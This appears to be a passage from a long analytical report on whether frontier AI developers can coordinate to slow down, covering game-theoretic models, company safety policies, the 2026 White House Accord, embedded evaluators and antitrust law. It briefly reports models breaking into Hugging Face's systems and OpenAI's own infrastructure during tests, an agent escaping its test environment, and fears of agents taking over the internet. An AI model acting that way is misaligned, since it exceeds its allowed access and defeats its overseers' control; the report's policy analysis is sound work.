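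Developers also know less about the danger than the students did. They have no equivalent of the range given even to students who didn't know the threshold, who were told that every value in it was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which players didn't know the odds. Some found still worse results than when players knew them, while others found no significant difference.

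Developers could agree on a definite limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. Everyone would then know what counts as a breach, but the limit wouldn't recreate the game in which eight out of ten groups succeeded. Those students kept their promises because falling one chip short would have cost each of them €15. Going slightly over a computing limit might do no harm, so the developers would have to punish breaches themselves.

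## Why do developers promise restraint only if their rivals join?

A company that slows down alone is immediately at a disadvantage. Its customers can move to a rival with a better model, which is easy for the many businesses that already buy from more than one developer. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave. Investors who paid for fast growth may refuse to fund the next model, while the company still has to pay for computing power. It may also lose influence over how governments regulate AI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

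In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else, which gave some idea of what a developer loses by doing so. During internal tests, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra seemed likely to be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security measures. Monitoring alone takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

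So a company will sometimes hold back without any promise from its rivals. But OpenAI was partly protecting itself. The models had also compromised part of its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Restraint that mainly protects other people is harder to explain to investors.

### Does leaving the race help a less careful rival?

Anthropic argues against stopping alone mainly on safety grounds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful research on safety.

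A developer that quits the race alone can raise the risk of disaster if it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build very powerful AI first. The careful one would run a 10% risk of disaster and each of the others a 20% risk, so the overall risk is about 16.7%. If the careful developer leaves and the others carry on as before, the risk rises to 20%.

The other developers might not carry on as before if the careful one left, though. In Gan's model of three racing developers, when one slows down drastically, the other two slow down as well. A public halt could also set an example, because the other companies' employees and customers would want to know why they were continuing. If the careful developer's departure cut the others' risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points, leaving would be the safer choice.

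The developer must also be right that it is the careful one. If all three would actually run a 20% risk, but each believes its own is 10%, each has an argument for staying in the race, but none makes anybody safer by staying. This is the saviour's trap applied to the decision to compete at all. A sincerely careful company and one that merely finds the belief convenient would give the same explanation, so outsiders need other evidence, such as an independent comparison of the companies' safeguards.

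### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once promised to pause training unilaterally. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

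On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, a rewrite that left out the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). One executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, such as maintaining its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two of these could require it to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive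 cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
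| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise of delay applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

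A company in the lead may also do worse by keeping its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slowed down until its rival caught up did worse than one that raced at once, unless the rival then slowed down too. Anthropic can promise to slow down, but it can't promise that its rival will do the same afterward. A company that cares about more than profit might slow down anyway, to use the time for safety work.

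People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, notes that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post recalled hearing Anthropic employees say, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Even if Anthropic was entitled to change the policy, rivals now have less reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite by itself.

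OpenAI's Charter contained a more generous offer. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under this offer, OpenAI would avoid giving way to a less careful rival, and the race would have one fewer competitor. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

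On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that leave out the Charter's offer (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the offer stands.

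Under the April 15, 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. After its slowdown in August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

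Google DeepMind has had a similar policy since May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The April 17, 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that some safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether it can release a model that people could misuse, it may consider whether similar models are already public with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. It may also treat its protection against theft of a model as adequate if it matches what others give to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay above its careless rival's level.

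### How a conditional promise removes the risk of going first

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if, and only if, named others do so too. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that held back alone got 0, so it needed to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before restraint was worthwhile. A conditional commitment removes the risk of holding back alone if the developer can see at once what its rival is doing. The developer then gets 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races, compared with 2 or 1 if it races regardless. The promise never leaves it worse off than racing would, so it no longer needs any confidence in its rival.

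Conditional promises can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is not enough. If the rival will hold back only if the developer does too, the developer gets 1 by racing and 3 by making the same promise.

An assurance contract extends conditional promises to a group. It binds nobody until enough members have signed, like a treaty with a minimum participation clause, so a developer can sign first and lose nothing if too few others join.

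Before an assurance contract takes effect, everyone can also easily check whether enough developers have signed, because counting signatures is simpler than judging how careful a rival is. The companies' policies lack this advantage. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on how those competitors behave, and there is no common text for them to sign.

### Where conditional promises break down

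The trigger may be too vague to settle whether the promise applies. Anthropic changed its definition of a highly capable model in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of AI progress increases. If AI tools doubled the pace while progress from other sources slowed by half, the total would stay the same, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This choice is reasonable because the policy aims to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. But a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promise can't tell in advance when it will apply.

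Someone also has to judge whether the condition has been met. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in, and that developers may have very different ideas of what good safety work looks like. Requiring strong evidence about every relevant competitor makes this harder. Suppose a company has four careful rivals and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It will get strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, it would not have to delay, even though every rival was careful.

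Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" alongside collective action by the companies. Until the companies all accept the same observer, each decides for itself whether its rivals have done enough to trigger its promise.

Two companies can also keep their promises and still race. If both adopted Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, each would have to delay only after getting strong evidence that the other's risks were contained. If neither had provided that evidence, neither would have to delay first. An assurance contract solves this problem because signatures bring it into force, but no developer has to sign. As with a treaty, each may wait for the others to sign, hoping to benefit from their restraint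 without joining.

Some conditions make matters worse by allowing a company to weaken its safeguards when its rivals do. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than a careless rival. If two companies had this rule, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other's level. But a third company without the rule could still lower the standard for both.

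The test of added risk has a similar weakness. Suppose one careless release has raised the yearly chance of serious harm to 10%, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Four companies could each compare their own release with a world the others had already made more dangerous, and decide that their contribution was too small to matter. Together they would raise the chance to 14%.

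### Can one company start a race to the top?

Anthropic's chief executive offers an alternative theory, the "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible without waiting for rivals to promise restraint (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In this theory, other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so rivals have to match them to compete for staff. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

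If holding back wins a company staff, customers and a better reputation, it changes the payoffs. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing was better by one point whatever the rival did, so a company that gained slightly more than one point by holding back would do so regardless of its rival's choice.

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

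This account comes from somebody defending his own strategy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The safety policies offer some further support for the theory. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's, and the current version lists Anthropic's policy among the work that informed it, although Google might have written one anyway. Less careful practices can spread too. By April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had policies that made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals did.

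In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that this pushes other companies to run both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to match it would improve safety too little to justify the extra speed. The recruitment evidence may also mislead, because candidates who want to seem a good fit have reason to exaggerate how much a practice matters to them.

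Amodei accepts part of this objection. He acknowledges in the essay that a leading company pulls others upward more strongly but also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to seek the lead. In the earlier case of three developers, Amodei's theory implies that if the careful one left, the others' risk would rise above 20% without its example. Mowshowitz's objection suggests that their risk might fall because they would have one fewer rival to outrun, but nobody has measured either effect.

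A race to the top should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see and that take little time. But a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic has committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, while he wants governments and the industry to set the pace of AI together.

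## How far did the leading developers get towards an agreement in 2026?

In June 2026, five months before Amodei's second essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments together slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether this could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

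In July the call spread to other companies' staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They all signed as employees, so the statement did not bind any company.

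The statement may still have brought developers closer to the belief threshold. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A developer that knows its rivals' senior scientists are worried has more reason to expect cooperation, though those scientists don't necessarily decide what their companies do.

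### Amodei's three steps

On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his first essay on the subject the next day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could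 greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

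Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but the second step, which contained the limits on speed, depended on everyone else.

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the essay within hours, Parekh writes, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Their endorsements did not oblige their companies to do anything. On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", AP reported.

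### The White House Accord

Fifteen days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of control that each agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
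2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They said they were "committed to doing this", but the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require them to publish audit results, and it leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". The title of Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sums up its status. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

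The Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which may be why Huang could sign it so soon after opposing Amodei's essay. Barrett found that environmental treaties usually attract many members only when cooperation achieves little, and an accord that both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can sign probably doesn't require much of either. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer was among the six.

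### What would the Accord change?

Gan does not expect the Accord to slow the race, but its audits might reduce the danger by pushing developers to devote more resources to safety research. In Gan's model, if each of the three developers doubled its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 10%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%, while the share for capability research would rise from 50% to 59%.

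Audits might also make safety research more productive. Gan calculated what would happen if the same effort produced more safety knowledge:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep their old speed | Share of computing power they then choose for capability research | Risk at that new speed | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
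| A quarter higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| Half higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

As AI becomes safer, a month's delay prevents less harm, so developers hurry more, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Cutting the risk from 75% to 59% would still be well worthwhile. No one knows whether the Accord's audits would raise productivity by half, or at all, and Gan did not try to estimate how well they would work.

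A voluntary promise to limit speed would not hold in Gan's model, but it could in Fudenberg and Koh's if each firm would quickly see the other break it. Outside evaluators could in principle tell rivals when to respond, but not if their findings stay inside the company they evaluate.

### Altman's three proposals

In mid-October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways to develop AI safely that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives a fuller account of that report in Chinese.

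Altman preferred an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could continue their research, but would have to accept inspections and safety rules once their models reached a certain capability. With an outside enforcer, they would need to trust each other less. Altman left open whether inspectors could enter a laboratory or stop a release, and the body would be of little use without those powers.

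Under the second proposal, which he named after Hassabis, the main developers would merge or do their frontier research through a single institution that supplied models to participating countries. This appeals to people worried about racing because, by Gan's formula, a single developer would accept delay as readily as three bound by a common rule. But a developer outside the merger would restart the race, and the members would have to agree on who was in charge. Hassabis's own formal proposal, from July, was much more modest. It called for a standards body to which companies could at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release.

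Altman named the third proposal after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One company would win the race by getting so far ahead that it could stop everybody else or, in Altman's phrase, melt their GPUs (the chips that AI runs on). Altman thought this proposal was very bad. Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an extreme illustration and had explained that he was not recommending it.

Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which approach to support. He said it could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree. A developer in an assurance game would act this way if it doubted that its rivals would hold back, but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that intended to race whatever they did. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this whether OpenAI would slow down if the others did.

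OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to open around the end of the year. It would support independent evaluators and help set up a system for reporting incidents. The companies disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others. On October 19, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to propose a policy on the speed of AI development or explain why it had not.

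### Two plans for a speed limit

Both companies published more specific ideas on November 30. Amodei's second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists its five parts: a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before a new model can help improve the next one; and capability thresholds that a developer could cross only with matching gains in safety.

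Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

A 14-day wait is a measurable limit, but it delays progress by much less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up their work by a quarter, they would lose about three days' progress at the new speed. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days' progress.

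The wait matters more if AI starts improving itself quickly. In a chain where each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 new models a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Anthropic's version would therefore stop a runaway acceleration in which models improved daily, but it would hardly affect a company that builds a new frontier model every few months. The longer wait that Amodei wants for everyone might slow such a company noticeably.

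OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To exceed each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

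OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is a single number that every developer can calculate, but they would all have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data, because a model easily predicts text it was trained on. A developer could also make a model more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools without improving its perplexity.

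Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than lose control of it. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. OpenAI has therefore accepted a limit in principle, but nobody has chosen a number for it to agree to.

### Could embedded evaluators catch a broken promise?

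An agreement on speed would need someone to check that developers were keeping to it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has given this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and are allowed to publish less. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

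Evaluators inside a company should be able to see whether it has started a large training run, because such a run occupies huge numbers of chips and many staff. They may even be able to measure the speed of research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

The 14-day wait would be harder to police. An evaluator could check the records of who used the new model, but would also have to judge why they used it. For example, if the safety team used it to speed up training software, capability researchers would benefit too. At OpenAI, an evaluator might find that the relevant work fell outside the agreed scope.

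Speed of reporting matters as much as access, because a company can benefit from cheating for as long as it holds up a report. A useful agreement would let evaluators tell the other members at once when a company breaks its promise, even if the details stay confidential. The evaluators would not have to catch every breach to deter cheating, as in Gan's example of two countries that pause together.

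The Accord also lets developers choose an external auditor who visits occasionally to review safety controls and who might not notice a secret training run. If Google, Meta or xAI chose such an auditor, Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they were keeping a promise to slow down but couldn't tell whether the others were.

### Did anybody slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, though not under any agreement:

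| Company and month | What it slowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the next one looked dangerous |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped from its isolated test environment |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, until January | To improve security and alignment; no incident had prompted it |
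| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | To improve the filters that detect misuse |

Parekh reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, so it can end them at any time.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The delay is substantial compared with the lead it puts at risk, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on safety is probably smaller. By Gan's figures, if all three developers in the model took six extra weeks to get through the most dangerous period, a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to about 28%. But Anthropic has delayed alone, and before that period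 begins.

The industry as a whole showed little sign of slowing. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, was using GPT-6.1 Sol by October 3 and released GPT-6.2 in November. Amazon released Ergo in December. Pauses in training take months to affect releases, so we can't yet judge the effect of the autumn's delays from these dates. But METR's finding suggests that research inside at least one company was getting faster.

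By December, six companies had agreed to oversight and one had accepted a numerical limit on its own speed, but none had accepted a limit that another company could hold it to. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how. Competition law may also be an obstacle, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted when Altman first raised the idea.

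### Are the companies serving themselves?

Some critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The leader in a race has an obvious interest in a rule that freezes everyone's position, and Karpf points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

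Amodei's second essay answers part of this. Under his proposed law, outsiders could block a company's training, so the company would no longer be regulating itself. He also wants states to keep the freedom to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted weak national rules to protect it would be unlikely to ask for either.

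The rules could still favor large companies. Huxiu reports that Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have long worried that heavy regulation would burden newcomers and strengthen the leaders. Huang has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to the competing developers, but the worry is reasonable. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.06% of its annual revenue at its October rate, while a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 5%. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare most newcomers, but not one that was about to catch up.

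The charge applies less well to the speed limit, because a waiting period or a capability threshold would bind the most advanced company first, while its followers could keep advancing until they reached the same level. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive audits and no speed limit.

The midterm elections may also have influenced the timing of these steps. The companies signed the Accord five weeks before the vote, which let the administration show that it was acting on AI without passing a law. Amodei and Altman published their plans after the Democrats had gained seats. Calls for new restrictions were growing at the time, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and companies that expect regulation have good reason to propose their own version first. But Anthropic had asked for a coordinated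 slowdown in June, and the employees' statement followed in July, so the election can explain the timing of the later steps better than it can explain the idea of a slowdown.

Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", Scientific American reported. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. A pause can also be convenient for the company. When Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

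Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, after falling below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading can't show why investors were buying, but it does suggest that they did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. That weakens the argument that investors would punish any company that slowed down. It also makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice. Investors' reaction to a six-month delay, or to a rival taking the lead during a delay, would be better evidence on both points.

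## Would antitrust law let rivals agree to slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI could each slow down in 2026 without antitrust trouble, because a company may decide for itself how fast to improve its products. Rivals who make that decision together risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". If four developers agree to hold back their next models, each can keep charging full price for its current model without worrying about losing customers to a better one.

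An agreement to slow down appeals to companies caught in a race largely because they could do so without losing customers to one another. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An antitrust lawyer would see that as the problem, since the fear of losing customers normally makes companies improve their products.

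### Condemned outright or weighed

Courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways, according to Lawfare. They treat nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal per se. A plaintiff then has to prove that the agreement existed, but not that it did harm, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

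Lawfare lists a coordinated pause among the hard cases. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output, and a pause limits the output of new models. But judges hesitate to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreements they have little experience with. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

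A slowdown might be hard to defend even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that a restraint on competition can't be justified by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

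Developers could argue instead that safety makes AI a better product. This argument works well for faults that customers notice, but less well for precautions that customers do not reward. Such precautions protect people who never buy AI as much as those who do, so a court might not count them as a benefit to competition.

### From shared research to a joint speed limit

The legal risk depends mostly on how much competition an agreement leaves:

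| Agreement | What it restricts | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Nothing | Low |
| Common safety tests | How companies measure safety | Low, if the tests are fair to outsiders |
| Common conditions for release | When a company may sell a model | Moderate to high |
| Joint cap on training or speed | How fast products may improve | High, and possibly illegal per se |

In 1984 Congress passed a law to encourage joint research, and it later extended the law to standards bodies. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the ventures it covers, and members that notify the government owe only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. But the law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

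Sharing carries more legal uncertainty, according to Lawfare, when companies need access to each other's unreleased models and proprietary safety research. A company that checks a rival's next model for dangers also learns how good that model is. Embedded evaluators could also reveal sensitive information if they report breaches to the other members, which is another reason to keep the details confidential.

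Standards bodies, such as the one OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning, ordinarily develop common tests. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought such a body might deal with safety concerns under existing law. The main danger is that members design tests that newcomers cannot afford or that favor their own models.

How much an agreement on release conditions limits competition depends heavily on its wording. If companies agree not to release a model until outsiders have tested whether it helps people make biological weapons, each can still try to pass the test first, and with a better model. If they instead agree not to release anything before March, they have stopped competing on release dates, however safe their models are.

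A joint cap carries the most antitrust risk because its whole purpose is to slow progress. Anthropic may impose a 14-day wait on itself, but if four companies promised each other the same wait, a court could examine their agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to do what antitrust law forbids. If the cap were unlawful, members could not sue one that cheated, and an assurance contract would not be binding even after every company had signed it.

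### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

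AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would be broader than Amodei's narrow waiver.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. The consumers pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paid subscriber to those services in the country. In the case, Buist v. Anthropic, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

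The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' endorsements as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses, but they cite the statement employees signed in July as an early sign of coordination. They say Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent.

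Stan notes that they do not claim the safety fears are fake. They also do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

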